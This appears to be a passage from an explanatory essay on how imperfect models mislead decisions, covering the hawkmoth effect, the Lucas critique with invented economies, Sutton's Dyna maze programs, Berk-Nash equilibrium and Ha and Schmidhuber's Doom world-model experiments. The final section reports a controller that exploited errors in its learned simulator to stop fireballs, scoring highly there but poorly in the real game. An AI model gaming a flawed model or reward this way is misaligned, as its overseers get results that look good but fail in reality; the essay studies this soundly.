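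In *An ineffective antidote for hawkmoths*, Frigg and Smith (2022) maintain that the criticisms fail. They claim that if a model is structurally unstable, structural error limits in principle how well it can provide probabilities for decisions. The 2014 paper opened with a broader claim, that the slightest structural error compromises the predictions of a nonlinear model (one whose results don't change in proportion to its inputs). The newer claim is easier to defend, but it leaves open the critics' question of how many models are structurally unstable.

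According to Lam, the two sides agree more than their tone suggests, since both think structural error is a real worry in some cases. The pond example is enough to establish this. It is a counterexample to the Freshman's rule that a model close to the truth must always give good predictions, though it doesn't show how often the rule fails.

### Forecasting averages

Many decisions depend on an average rather than on any particular week. Someone deciding whether to keep a boat on the pond for twenty years cares how many fish there usually are. The Freshman's equation gives a long-run average of 0.5, and the true one gives about 0.4975. These are close enough that the Freshman can give sound advice about the boat, even though he can't say whether week 10 will be good for fishing.

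Frigg and colleagues found something similar when they ran their clouds for longer. At weeks 16 and 32, the two clouds had spread over the whole scale and looked much alike again. The Freshman's probabilities were most misleading earlier, when his cloud had already drifted to the wrong place but was still narrow enough to look informative.

They reply that one can't count on this elsewhere, because similar equations needn't have similar long-run averages. Unlike the pond, the climate is also not stationary, so it has no fixed long-run pattern for a model to reproduce. The pond is therefore no evidence that climate averages are easy to predict, though this doesn't show that they are hard to predict either.

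The amount of detail in a prediction also matters. Frigg and colleagues' main real-world target was UKCP09, a British project that offered daily weather series on a 5-kilometre grid decades ahead, and forecasts such as the temperature of the hottest day in central London in 2080. They think the hawkmoth effect seriously threatens such predictions, but say it casts no doubt on human-caused climate change, which is supported by basic physics and observation. A planner needs much less detail from a model to decide whether a city should prepare for hotter summers than to decide how much heat a particular railway line must withstand in 2080.

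### Deciding when to trust a forecast

In *Escape from model-land*, Thompson and Smith (2019) call the imaginary place where a model is true "model-land". A probability calculated there applies to the model, and the forecaster needs a further reason to think it applies to the world. Thompson and Smith describe two ways to get such a reason.

When outcomes are known quickly, forecasters can check many forecasts against outcomes that weren't used to build the model, as weather forecasters do every day. Before opening the casino, the Freshman could have recorded a few dozen four-week forecasts and counted how often the population landed in bins he had called nearly impossible. This would have shown him that his odds would ruin him, even without the true equation or any theorem about stability.

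No such record exists for a forecast about 2080, and good results on tomorrow's weather are weak evidence about it, much as the tests on small pieces of foam were weak evidence about a large one. Thompson and Smith's other way out is expert judgement about what the model leaves out and how much it matters. Experts can also be wrong, and Lam notes that nobody has settled how to build their judgement into a forecast systematically.

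Modellers can learn something in the meantime by changing the equation. *Sensitivity Analysis*, a guide to teaching methods for testing models, lists the hawkmoth effect beside the butterfly effect among the reasons why models are fragile. A warden who reran the week-10 forecast with several slightly different equations would get very different populations, and would know not to spend money based on any one of them. Agreement among the variants would have been some reassurance, although the true equation might still differ from them all. Lam recommends a similar standard for climate models. He asks only that a particular projection be stable enough for the decision that depends on it, because requiring the whole model to be structurally stable might disqualify most of them.

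## Economic policy models when people change their behaviour

People, unlike the fish in the pond, may change their behaviour when they learn about a policy, and the equations that described them before may then stop being true. In *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), Robert Lucas argued that this made the large economic models of his day useless for comparing policies, however well they forecast. Economists now call this the *Lucas critique*, though Lucas credited most of it to earlier economists, going back to Frank Knight in 1921.

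### What a fitted equation records

The models Lucas had in mind were sets of equations for how much households spend, how much firms invest and how fast wages and prices rise. He summarised them as

next period's economy = *F*(this period's economy, policy, θ, chance),

where θ is a list of numbers such as the share of an extra dollar that households spend. Economists estimated θ from past data. To compare two tax policies, they ran the model forward once with each, using the same θ both times. Lucas's objection to this has four steps.

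1. The numbers in θ summarise people's decisions about how much to spend, invest or charge.
2. Those decisions depend on what people expect. A household that thinks a pay rise will last spends more of it than one that thinks it is temporary.
3. What people expect depends on the policy, so they revise their expectations when they notice that the policy has changed.
4. A new policy therefore changes θ, and a simulation that keeps the old θ shows what people would do if they still expected the old policy.

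Suppose most changes in income don't last, and households have learned to spend only 30 cents of each extra dollar at first. The government then announces a permanent payment of $1,000 a year. An equation fitted to their past spending predicts that each household will spend $300 more in the first year, but a household that believes the announcement can spend the whole $1,000. Here the prediction catches up after some years, but Lucas showed that it may never do so if the payment grows each year.

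Lucas's argument concerns the difference between the true values of θ before and after a policy change, so it applies even if economists had estimated the earlier values exactly.

### Buying lower unemployment with inflation

Models of the time contained a *Phillips curve*, a fitted relation in which unemployment is lower when inflation is higher. Simulations with these models implied that a government could keep unemployment down permanently by accepting more inflation, although Milton Friedman and Edmund Phelps had argued that it could not.

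In an invented economy, unemployment is 6 per cent when inflation equals what people expect, and falls by half a point for each point of unexpected inflation:

unemployment = 6 − 0.5 × (inflation − expected inflation).

For years, the central bank has aimed at 2 per cent inflation and people have expected 2 per cent. Actual inflation has varied between 1 and 3 per cent by accident. An economist who fits a line to these years finds that

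unemployment = 7 − 0.5 × inflation.

The model fits every year perfectly and predicts 4 per cent unemployment at 6 per cent inflation, so the government raises inflation to 6 per cent. In the table, people correct half of their error each year.

| | Expected inflation | Actual inflation | Unemployment predicted by the fitted line | Actual unemployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 2% | 2% | 6% | 6% |
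| Year 1 | 2% | 6% | 4% | 4% |
| Year 2 | 4% | 6% | 4% | 5% |
| Year 3 | 5% | 6% | 4% | 5.5% |
| Eventually | 6% | 6% | 4% | 6% |
| First year back at 2% | 6% | 2% | 6% | 8% |

Unemployment returns to its original level, but inflation stays at 6 per cent. Cutting inflation back to 2 per cent then raises unemployment while people still expect 6 per cent.

Suppose the government considers four points of inflation as bad as one point of unemployment. The old policy then has a loss of 6 + 2/4 = 6.5. The fitted line predicts a loss of 4 + 6/4 = 5.5 for the new policy, but the actual loss eventually rises to 6 + 6/4 = 7.5. This is a value inversion only over a long enough horizon. The new policy is better in the first year and no worse in the second, and a government facing an election might care only about those two years.

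The fitted line has a structural error because it leaves out expected inflation. The Freshman could have noticed his error after a week by comparing his forecast with the pond. The economist could not have noticed hers this way, because expected inflation never moved in the data and the line's predictions were accurate until the government acted on them.

Lucas also explained why unexpected inflation might raise output at all. A baker who sees the price of bread rise can't tell at first whether people want more bread or all prices are going up. Only the first is a reason to bake more. In Lucas's model, sellers treat a fraction

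τ² ÷ (τ² + σ²)

of an unexpected price rise as specific to their own market, where τ² is the variance of prices between markets and σ² is the variance of the general price level around what people expected. If τ² is 4 and σ² is 1, the fraction is 80 per cent. If the government makes inflation more erratic and σ² rises to 12, the fraction falls to 25 per cent, and each surprise has less effect. So the slope of the line can change as well as its position.

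### A tax credit that works better than predicted

The same mistake can make a policy look too weak. An investment tax credit lowers a firm's taxes when it buys equipment. Robert Hall and Dale Jorgenson estimated the effects of such credits by assuming that firms regard every tax change as permanent. But governments often want a credit to be temporary, so that firms hurry to invest during a slump.

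Suppose a machine costs $100 and loses 15 per cent of its value in a year, and the interest rate is 14 per cent. Both rates are from Lucas, but the price is invented. Using the machine for a year costs the firm the purchase price plus interest, minus the machine's value at the end of the year. The table compares a permanent 10 per cent credit with an occasional one, which lasts one year at a time and has a one in five chance of returning after any year without it.

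| | Price plus interest | Expected value after a year | Cost of a year's use |
|---|---|---|---|
| No credit, and none expected | $114.00 | $85.00 | $29.00 |
| Permanent credit | $102.60 | $76.50 | $26.10 |
| Occasional credit, not available this year | $114.00 | $83.30 | $30.70 |
| Occasional credit, available this year | $102.60 | $85.00 | $17.60 |

A permanent credit saves the firm only $2.90, because next year's machines will be cheap too, which lowers the resale value of the one it buys now. An occasional credit saves the firm $13.10 when it becomes available, about 4.5 times as much. Lucas got the same ratio for the effect on investment. He assumed that firms adjust fully within a year, and expected the ratio to be somewhat smaller if they take longer. A government that relied on the permanent-credit estimate might reject a temporary credit that would have worked well.

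### Predicting and intervening

The economist can use the fitted line to predict what unemployment will probably be in a year when inflation happens to be 3 per cent. This prediction will be correct as long as the central bank keeps aiming at 2 per cent. A similar-sounding question is what unemployment will be if the government decides to hold inflation at 3 per cent from now on. That question is about an *intervention*, and the economist can't answer it from past data without some further reason to think that people will go on behaving as they did.

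A model that predicts people's behaviour well can fail once someone uses it to choose actions. A driver who notices that a side street is always empty at eight can use it every morning. If a navigation company sends all its customers down the same street, they will find it full. Whether the model fails depends partly on how many people respond to the policy and whether they know about it. The same problem can arise in any simulation that includes people, such as the simulated customers and companies used to train some AI systems.

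Lucas thought forecasters' habits showed that their success depended little on a fixed θ. They refitted their equations often, rarely used data from before 1947, and shifted their forecasts by the average of their recent errors. Someone who does this can forecast the next few months well even while θ drifts, but learns nothing about how a new policy would change it. Thompson and Smith's advice to check forecasts against outcomes therefore needs qualifying, because a good record is a reason to trust further forecasts made under the same policy but much weaker evidence about forecasts made under a different one.

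### Looking for the shift

Lucas, writing during a period of high inflation, said that the fitted Phillips curves had roughly predicted its first phase, but not the unfavourable shift in the curve that followed. Inflation and unemployment both rose during the 1970s, which is hard to explain with a fixed trade-off but easy if people had come to expect inflation. But this was one episode with several possible causes, including a jump in oil prices, and Keynesian economists questioned how much of it Lucas's argument explained.

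Ericsson and Irons (1995) looked for such shifts more systematically in *The Lucas Critique in Practice*. They collected every article in a large citation index that cited Lucas's paper and found virtually no empirical evidence for the critique. They also reported many studies that count against it, including their own test on the demand for money in Britain. These studies used a *super exogeneity test*, which checks whether a fitted relation stays the same when the behaviour of its inputs changes.

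The test may miss shifts that occur. Lindé applied it to data from an artificial economy in *Testing for the Lucas Critique* (2001) and concluded that it could not detect them in small samples. Rudebusch objects in *Assessing the Lucas Critique in Monetary Policy Models* (working paper 2002, journal version 2005) that artificial economies like Lindé's don't reproduce real fluctuations well.

Rudebusch built artificial economies using estimates from American data. The people in them looked ahead and knew the central bank's rule, so the critique was true by construction. Each economy ran for 30 years under one rule and then 30 years under another. The rules were based on estimates of how the Federal Reserve had behaved before and after about 1980. He then fitted a standard model without expectations to the simulated data and tested whether its coefficients had changed between the two halves.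 He repeated this 5,000 times for each combination of economy and rules.

A test of this kind gives a false alarm about 5 per cent of the time. In the economies where people looked ahead, it typically detected a change in about 6 per cent of the runs, and never in more than 15.8 per cent. When Rudebusch made the economy about twice as sensitive to interest rates, the highest detection rate rose to 45 per cent. The changes in the coefficients also made little difference to the fitted model's predictions, so the weakness of the test does not fully explain the low detection rates.

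This is good evidence that the critique can be true and still matter little for some real policy changes. But Rudebusch deliberately left out changes in the inflation target. In the invented economy, raising the target from 2 to 6 per cent changes the line's constant from 7 to 9 but not its slope. He calls this kind of shift an obvious effect of the critique and doesn't test for it.

Rudebusch also had to alter the early rules. One estimate was that the Federal Reserve had raised interest rates by only 0.81 points for each extra point of inflation. That response would have made his simulated economies unstable, so he used 1.1 instead. In *The Lucas critique and the stability of empirical models*, Surico and Lubik (2010) ran simulations in which the early response was weak enough for inflation to rise just because people expected it to. They found that changing the rule altered both the fitted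 model's coefficients and the size of its errors. The two studies may therefore disagree partly because they treated the years before 1980 differently.

All these studies can test only the kinds of policy change that governments have made. Rudebusch warns that a relation that held through past changes may not be suitable for judging a policy unlike those already tried.

### Models built from preferences

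Lucas proposed treating θ as a function of the policy rule and estimating that function. Economists who followed him built models from people's preferences and the available technology, which they hoped would stay the same under any policy. The people in such a model know the government's rule and work out their best response to it. These models replace the fixed θ with *rational expectations*, the assumption that people's forecasts match what the model itself implies. *Rational Expectations and Policy Evaluation in Macroeconometric Models* took a less drastic approach, adding this assumption to two existing models and using them to simulate different rates of money growth.

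Lucas thought economists could predict how people would respond to a policy only if it followed rules that people understand. If a government makes a series of unannounced decisions, nobody can predict when people will notice the pattern or how they will interpret it. He concluded that policymakers who want to predict how citizens will respond must take them "into their confidence".

But models built from preferences are simplified too, and their supposedly stable parts may also change. Estrella and Fuhrer (1999) developed tests of whether they do. Rudebusch points out that researchers had rejected stability for several such models, including one that Estrella and Fuhrer examined. The blog post *All New Classical Models Are Subject to the Lucas Critique* (2015) gives a possible reason. Such models assume that the economy is in equilibrium, with everyone's plans fitting together. If this assumption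 was closer to true when economists estimated the model than when they use it to forecast, the forecast will be wrong.

These models also usually assume that people treat the current rule as permanent, even though the economist is using the model to consider replacing it. People who have seen one change of rule might reasonably expect another. For this reason, the economist Christopher Sims objected that Lucas had described an unrealistic situation. Grossman, in *Counterfactuals, Forecasts, and Choice-Theoretic Modelling of Policy*, likewise reports an argument that the method of Lucas and his colleague Thomas Sargent is itself open to the critique.

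These objections don't make the fitted line reliable. A model can be wrong about people's preferences and still correctly assume that they notice 6 per cent inflation when it lasts for years. In the invented economy, that assumption is enough to predict that unemployment will return to 6 per cent.

### Putting a new policy together from old surprises

Economists may not always have to choose between a fitted line and a theory of preferences. Central banks occasionally depart from their usual rule, for example by raising interest rates more than inflation would normally lead them to, and researchers can measure what happens next. *What Can Time-Series Regressions Tell Us About Policy Counterfactuals?* (McKay and Wolf, 2023) shows when such *policy shocks* contain enough information to predict the effects of a different rule.

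The central assumption is that households and firms respond to current and expected future interest rates, but not to the reasons for them. Announcing a suitable combination of policy surprises today then has the same effect as adopting a new rule that leads to the same interest rates.

Suppose oil prices rise and someone wants to know how inflation would have changed if the central bank had not reacted. The numbers below are invented and show changes in percentage points.

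| | Interest rate, year 1 | Interest rate, year 2 | Inflation, year 1 | Inflation, year 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oil price rise with the usual reaction | +1 | +0.5 | +2 | +1 |
| Surprise A: a higher rate this year only | +1 | 0 | −0.4 | −0.2 |
| Surprise B: news this year of a higher rate next year | 0 | +1 | −0.3 | −0.5 |
| Oil price rise with no reaction | 0 | 0 | +2.55 | +1.45 |

The last row is the first row minus all of A and half of B. Surprise B is needed because people in year 1 already respond to what they expect in year 2. An older method, by Sims and Tao Zha, uses only one kind of surprise and repeats it each year. It would cancel the year-2 increase with a second surprise in year 2, giving year-1 inflation of 2.4 instead of 2.55. Interest rates then follow the new rule, but nobody expected them to, so the Lucas critique still applies.

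In principle, the new method needs a separate measured surprise for every future date that matters. McKay and Wolf had two, one with a short-lived effect on interest rates and one with a more gradual one, and looked for the combination that came closest to each new rule. For a shock to investment, the combinations came close to several rules, but not to holding the interest rate fixed, as in the table.

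The method also assumes that a surprise twice as large has twice the effect, whatever state the economy is in. It fails if people use the central bank's actions to infer things they can't observe themselves, as in Lucas's 1972 model. McKay and Wolf recommend it for comparing ways of responding to booms and slumps, but say it is less suitable for changes in the inflation target. A government considering raising its target from 2 to 6 per cent would still need a theory of what people would come to expect.

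## A maze-running program whose model goes out of date

The government in the invented economy discovered its model's error only by acting on the model. An agent that keeps acting keeps getting new evidence, and experiments by the computer scientist Richard Sutton show when that evidence corrects a wrong model and when it doesn't. Sutton's *Integrated Architectures for Learning, Planning, and Reacting Based on Approximating Dynamic Programming* (1990) describes Dyna, a family of programs that learn their way through a maze. In the experiments below, from Sutton's *Integrated Modeling and Control Based on Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Programming*, the maze changes after the program has learned it.

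### Replaying remembered moves

The maze is a grid with walls, a start square and a goal square. The program can move up, down, left or right, and stays where it is if it runs into a wall. When it reaches the goal, it gets a reward of 1 and returns to the start. All other moves give no reward. The program has no map at first. It keeps an estimate of the value of each move from each square. The version called Dyna-Q improves these estimates by repeating five steps.

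1. The program acts, usually by making the move with the highest estimate.
2. It sees where it ends up and whether it got a reward, and adjusts its estimate for that move.
3. It records what happened. These records are its model.
4. It picks squares and moves at random, looks up in the model where they would lead, and adjusts its estimates as if it had really made those moves. In the experiments with changing mazes, it simulated ten moves for each real one.
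5. It acts again, using the improved estimates.

Real and simulated moves lead to the same adjustment:

new estimate = old estimate + β × (reward + γ × best estimate in the next square − old estimate).

Here β sets how far each correction goes, and γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. If γ is 0.95 and the estimates have settled, the first move of a 10-move path to the goal is worth 0.95⁹, or about 0.63, and the first move of a 16-move path is worth 0.95¹⁵, or about 0.46.

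Each simulated step covers only one move, but repeated replay passes the value of the goal back from square to square until the estimates reflect the whole path. The program therefore needs a lot fewer real moves to learn the maze. In one test, an older version called Dyna-AHC had usually found the best path by its fourth trip when it simulated 100 moves for each real one. Without simulation, it had learned only the last move before the goal by halfway through its second trip.

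*Dyna, an Integrated Architecture for Learning, Planning, and Reacting*, a short 1991 introduction, accepts that the program will plan with "ofttimes incorrect world models". A model the program learned from its own moves can become incorrect if the maze changes.

### One path closes and another opens

In both experiments, a wall with a gap at one end separates the start from the goal. John Weatherwax (2007) reprogrammed the first experiment on a grid with six rows and nine columns, putting the start in the fourth column of the bottom row and the goal in the top right corner. The shortest path takes 10 moves through a gap at the right edge and 16 through a gap at the left edge.

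| | Blocking maze | Shortcut maze |
|---|---|---|
| Gap at first | right | left |
| Change | right gap closes, left gap opens | right gap opens as well |
| Time of the change | after 1,000 moves | after 3,000 moves |
| Best path before and after | 10 moves, then 16 | 16 moves, then 10 |
| Dyna-Q | finds the new path after about 800 moves | keeps to the old path |

In the blocking maze, the model is too hopeful about the right gap. The program therefore walks to the gap, runs into the wall and records that the move no longer works. Replay then lowers the estimates along the old path. A model that is too hopeful about an action tends to send the agent to the very place where it can discover the error. (An agent that learns entirely inside a simulation has no such protection, and may end up exploiting the model's errors instead.)

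Running into the wall corrects the model about the right gap but doesn't reveal the left one. This is probably why the program needed about 800 moves, enough for 80 trips along the old path, to find the left gap. It found it because the old path no longer led to reward, and it wandered behind the wall until it came across the opening. Sutton averaged the results over 50 runs. Dyna-AHC, which stores its habits separately from its estimates, received almost no reward after the path closed. Sutton doesn't explain why, but strong habits may take a long time to unlearn even after the model is right.

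In the shortcut maze, the model undervalues the right gap, and the old path still works. The program reaches the goal in 16 moves, as its model predicts, so nothing it sees contradicts the model. Like the driver who reached work in exactly the 60 minutes his model predicted, it never finds out about the faster route. This is a value inversion, because the model ranks the left path above the faster right one. Over 3,000 moves, the program can make about 187 trips, when it could have made 300.

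More simulation doesn't help, because every simulated move comes from the same outdated records. Occasional random moves don't help much either. Suppose the program makes one move in ten at random, with each of the four directions equally likely. To go directly from the start through the right gap, it must make at least six moves that it doesn't rate highest. The chance of making all six is about 0.025⁶, or one in four billion.

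### A bonus for moves not tried lately

Sutton's remedy, Dyna-Q+, keeps track of how long ago the program last tried each move in the real maze. During replay, it adds a bonus to the reward for a move:

bonus = *k* × √(number of steps since the program last tried the move),

where *k* is a small constant. In an invented example, *k* is 0.001 and the model rates a move 0.03 below the program's usual one. After 900 steps the bonus reaches 0.001 × 30 = 0.03, and soon afterwards the program tries the move again. If nothing has changed, the count goes back to zero and the program waits another 900 steps. A move that the model rates 0.3 below the usual one has to wait 90,000 steps, because a gap ten times as large takes a hundred times as long to close. The program therefore retests everything eventually, but spends most of its tests on moves that need only a small improvement to become worthwhile.

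Dyna-Q+ was the only one of the three programs to find the shortcut. Adding the bonus during replay seems to have been important, because replay then passes the bonus back from square to square like any other reward, so the program can plan a walk across the whole maze just to test a move at the far end. A variant in a textbook exercise adds the bonus only when the program chooses its next real move, so it affects only moves from the program's current square. Weatherwax (2005) tested this variant informally on the shortcut maze and found, as one would expect, that the program didn't explore enough to find the new path.

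The bonus makes some trips longer. In the layout above, a program that checks the right gap and finds it closed has used six moves to get there and one into the wall, and it needs 20 more to reach the goal through the left gap, for a total of 27 instead of 16. If the gap is open, every later trip is six moves shorter, so two trips make up for one failed check. But the program has no information about where to check, so it has to keep retesting all 180 moves, four from each of 45 squares.

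Sutton found that Dyna-Q+ learned the original long path faster than the other programs, but earned rewards at a slightly lower rate before the shortcut opened. In a maze that never changes, it eventually does worse than Dyna-Q. He suggested that a program might learn to adjust *k* to how often its world changes. To do that, it would still have to solve the original problem of noticing changes in places it seldom visits.

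Testing is also unusually safe in these mazes, since a bad guess only wastes time. The bonus favours any action the agent hasn't tried lately, even a dangerous one such as driving over ice. If an agent can't survive a bad guess, it may be better to leave a pessimistic model uncorrected.

### When the truth is not among the candidates

Dyna-Q can record any maze of this kind, so it needs only the right observations to correct its model. Other agents use evidence to decide among a limited set of models. The standard method is Bayes's rule. The agent gives each model a probability, multiplies it by how likely the latest observation would be if that model were true, and rescales the results to add up to one.

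Suppose a coin is fair, but an agent thinks it lands heads either 40 per cent or 80 per cent of the time. One head and one tail have a combined probability of 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24 under the 40 per cent hypothesis and 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 under the 80 per cent hypothesis, so each such pair multiplies the odds in favour of 40 per cent by 1.5. After 50 heads and 50 tails, an agent that started with even odds favours 40 per cent by more than 600 million to one, and further flips only make it more certain. It will pay 55 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if the coin lands tails, and lose five cents on average every time.

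Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, showed that this happens in general under certain conditions. With enough data, belief ends up confined to the truth if it is among the candidates, and otherwise to the candidates closest to it. The measure of closeness is relative entropy, which Frigg and colleagues also used to compare the two apprentices' forecasts. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, extended the result to models too flexible for any finite list of numbers to describe.

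An agent's beliefs may never settle on any of the models it considers. Suppose a coin is fair, but the agent considers only a 40 or 60 per cent chance of heads, which are equally far from the truth. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of 60 per cent by 1.5, and each tail divides them by 1.5. After 55 heads and 45 tails, the agent favours 60 per cent by 58 to one, but a run of tails can later make it just as confident of 40 per cent. Its confidence keeps swinging between the two for as long as the coin is tossed.

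### A seller who learns from her own prices

The coin lands the same way whatever the agent bets, but in most decisions what an agent observes depends on what it does, so its choices also affect which wrong model fits best. In *Berk-Nash Equilibrium* (2014, published in *Econometrica* in 2016), Esponda and Pouzo worked out what such an agent ends up believing and doing. In a *Berk-Nash equilibrium*, the agent does what is best given its beliefs, and it believes only in the candidate models that are closest to the truth, judged by the data its own behaviour produces.

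One of their examples is a seller who can charge 2 or 10 for a product that costs her nothing to make. On average she sells 34 units at the low price and 2 at the high one, so her true average revenue is 68 or 20, and she should always charge 2. She believes that average sales follow a straight line,

sales = *a* − *b* × price,

with *a* between 33 and 40 and *b* between 3 and 3.5. The line through the two true points has *a* = 42 and *b* = 4, which she doesn't consider. The table shows which line fits best under different habits, and the revenue it predicts.

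| How often she charges 2 | Best-fitting line | Predicted revenue at 2 | Predicted revenue at 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always | 40 − 3 × price | 68 | 100 |
| Never | several fit equally well | 54 to 60 | 20 |
| 35 times in 36 | 40 − 3.33 × price | 66.7 | 66.7 |
| 9 times in 10 | 40 − 3.5 × price | 66 | 50 |

If she always charges 2, the best-fitting line matches her sales exactly but predicts that charging 10 would bring in 100, so she tries it. If she always charges 10, every line that fits makes 2 look better, so she goes back to it. The only equilibrium is the third row, where the two prices look equally good to her and she charges 2 in 35 out of 36 periods on average.

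Her accounts wouldn't reveal the error, because her true average revenue is (35 × 68 + 20) ÷ 36, or 66.7, exactly what her model predicts. The error shows only when she looks at the prices separately, since she sells 2 units at the high price and her line predicts 6.7. She could find it by following Box's advice to look for patterns in a model's errors, but not by using Bayes's rule, which only compares the lines she already considers.

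More exploration would help her differently from the way it helps Dyna-Q+. If she tested a price of 10 in one period out of ten, her best line would still be wrong, but it would correctly rank 2 above 10. Compared with always charging 2, these tests would cost her an average of 4.8 per period, more than the 1.3 she loses in equilibrium. If she stopped testing, new sales at the low price would gradually return her to the line that favours 10.

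In another of Esponda and Pouzo's examples, based on a story by Tversky and Kahneman, an instructor praises good performances and criticizes bad ones. Each student's results vary purely by chance, so her feedback makes no difference. If she criticizes everyone below average, those students improve by an average of 0.8 standard deviations next time, and the students she praised get worse by the same amount. She concludes that criticism works and praise does harm. If she responds by criticizing everyone less than one standard deviation above average, the apparent advantage of criticism grows from 1.6 to 1.8 standard deviations, which seems to justify the extra criticism.

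### When learning finds the best action

Esponda and Pouzo prove that if the behaviour of such agents settles down, it settles into a Berk-Nash equilibrium. They also show that an agent acting alone then does what is actually best if two conditions hold. The truth must be among the models it considers, and all the models that best fit its data must agree about the results of every action, including those it no longer takes.

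The seller fails the first condition. The shortcut maze resembles a case that meets the first condition but fails the second, although Dyna-Q doesn't use Bayes's rule. The program could represent a maze with an open right gap, but the data from its usual path fit a closed gap equally well. The bonus works by leading the program to collect data about moves it has stopped making.

When several agents respond to one another, the same two conditions guarantee only that each does the best it can given what the others do. Esponda and Pouzo apply this to a government whose model leaves out expected inflation, as the fitted line in the invented economy does. Suppose the government of that economy minimizes the square of unemployment plus the square of inflation, and refits its line as people's expectations change. It ends up with 3 per cent inflation and 6 per cent unemployment. A government that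 knew the true equation but took people's expectations as given would get the same result. Both governments would be better off if inflation and expected inflation were zero, since unemployment would still be 6 per cent.

An agent can also fail the first condition and still choose well. Esponda and Pouzo consider a worker who doesn't realise that her tax rate rises with her income. In an invented version, someone who earns *x* thousand dollars pays *x*²/200 thousand in tax, and the effort of earning it is as bad for her as losing another *x*²/200 thousand. Her best choice is to earn 50 thousand dollars. She then pays 12.5 thousand in tax, which is 25 per cent of her income, but she would pay about 50 cents in tax on one more dollar.

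A worker who assumes that everyone pays a fixed percentage of income mistakes her average tax rate for the rate on the next dollar. She settles at an income of about 67 and works too much for what she keeps. Another worker, whose tax bills vary a little from year to year, fits them with a straight line that need not pass through zero. She is also wrong about the tax schedule, but the slope of her line at an income of 50 is the true rate on the next dollar, so she earns 50. Her model would badly mispredict the tax on an income of 100, but she doesn't need that prediction as long as she is deciding only whether to work slightly more or less.

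## An agent that learned to beat its own simulator

The maze program, the seller and the worker all kept acting in the world while they learned, so real results could correct some of their errors. In *World Models*, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) trained a program to play part of the video game Doom entirely inside a simulation that another program had learned from recordings of the game. Some versions became nearly unbeatable in the simulation but were no better at the real game than a player who moves at random.

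### The game and its imitation

In the task, called Take Cover, monsters on the far side of a room shoot fireballs at the player, who can move left, move right or stay put. The score is the number of time steps the player survives, up to a limit of 2,100, or about a minute. The task counts as solved if the player's average score over 100 consecutive games is above 750.

Ha and Schmidhuber recorded 10,000 games played with random moves. Their program has three parts, and the first two learned from these recordings.

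1. The image compressor turns each picture of the game into 64 numbers, from which it can roughly redraw the picture.
2. The next-state predictor takes those numbers, the player's move and its own memory of the game so far. It gives probabilities for the next 64 numbers, and a probability that the player is about to die.
3. The controller picks the move. It multiplies each of the 64 numbers, and each of the 1,024 numbers in the predictor's memory, by a weight and adds up the results. The total falls in one of three ranges, which stand for left, stay and right.

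The compressor and the predictor have about six million adjustable numbers between them, and the controller has only its 1,088 weights.

After training, the predictor could stand in for Doom. At each step, the controller chose a move and the predictor drew the next state at random from its own probabilities, until the predicted chance of death passed 50 per cent. Ha and Schmidhuber trained the controller in this simulated game with a search method modelled on evolution. They tested 64 sets of weights at a time, scored each set by its average survival time over 16 simulated games, and used the scores to generate the next 64.

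The imitation got many things right, such as stopping the player at walls and keeping fireballs from several monsters moving in the right directions. But the compressor reproduced the pattern of bricks on the side walls and got the number of monsters wrong. It was trained only to redraw the image, so a patch of bricks counted for as much as a monster of the same size. Ho and colleagues instead scored a simplified picture of a maze by how well the resulting plan worked in the real maze.

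### Monsters that never fired

In the early experiments, the search produced a controller that, in some simulated games, moved in a way that kept the monsters from firing any fireballs. At other times, its movements made a fireball vanish as it began to form. Doom has no rule that lets a player's movements stop fireballs like this, so the same movements give no protection in the real game.

This is *model exploitation*, in which an optimiser settles on behaviour that scores well only because of the model's errors. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) retells the case under the heading "Playing the Model, Not the Game". The search used nothing but survival times, which are equally good for a controller that dodges fireballs and one that prevents them. The more sets of weights it tried, the likelier it was that an error would favour one of them. (According to a proof in *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable*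 (2026), value inversions are essentially unavoidable when the set of possible policies is large.)

The Doom controller practiced entirely inside the flawed model, so it had no chance to discover the error by acting outside the model, the way Dyna-Q did when it hit the wall at the closed gap.

Ha and Schmidhuber give two reasons why exploits were easy to find. First, the predictor was unreliable in situations unlike those in its recordings. Random players survive only about 210 steps on average, so the recordings presumably contained little of what a skilled player would meet. Second, the controller's inputs included the predictor's memory. Someone playing Doom sees only the screen, but this controller could respond to the numbers from which the simulation computed its next state.

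### Adding randomness

To make exploits harder to find, Ha and Schmidhuber adjusted the randomness of the simulated game with a setting called *temperature*. A common way to do this is to raise each probability to the power 1/temperature, then rescale the results so they add up to one. For example, if the predictor gave a monster a 5 per cent chance of starting a fireball at the next step, a temperature of 1 would leave that chance unchanged and 1.3 would raise it to about 9 per cent. A temperature of 0.5 would lower it to about 0.3 per cent, and 0.1 to about one in six trillion.

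The table gives average survival in time steps, with the standard deviation after the ± sign. The real scores for the trained controllers come from 100 games each.

| Temperature in training | Simulated score | Real score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 ± 140 | 193 ± 58 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 ± 277 | 196 ± 50 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 ± 690 | 868 ± 511 |
| 1.15 | 918 ± 546 | 1,092 ± 556 |
| 1.30 | 732 ± 269 | 753 ± 139 |
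| Random moves | | 210 ± 108 |
| Best score on a public leaderboard | | 820 ± 58 |

At a temperature of 0.1, the simulated monsters did not fire, whatever the player did. The controller came close to the maximum score without skill or a special trick, because almost any controller would have done the same. In the real game it survived 193 steps. Ha and Schmidhuber describe this as worse than random play, though the 17-step gap is small compared with the variation between games.

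At higher temperatures the monsters do fire, and the same movement can lead to different results in different runs. A trick that depends on the predictor reacting in one exact way then works only in some runs, while stepping out of a fireball's path works in most. With too much randomness, fireballs swerve unpredictably and the player sometimes dies for no visible reason. Playing well then makes less difference to the score, so the search has more trouble telling better controllers from worse ones. The controller trained at a temperature of 1.30 scored lower on average than the one trained at 1.15, but its scores varied less.

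The best controller was trained at a temperature of 1.15, although the simulation at 1.30 predicted the real score most accurately. The simulated and real scores differ by 174 steps at 1.15 and by only 21 at 1.30. The simulation at 1.15 was harder than the real game, but the controller learned more from it that was useful in Doom. *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution* (2018), a later version of the work, also describes the real score of 1,092 steps as much higher than the score in the "more difficult virtual environment".

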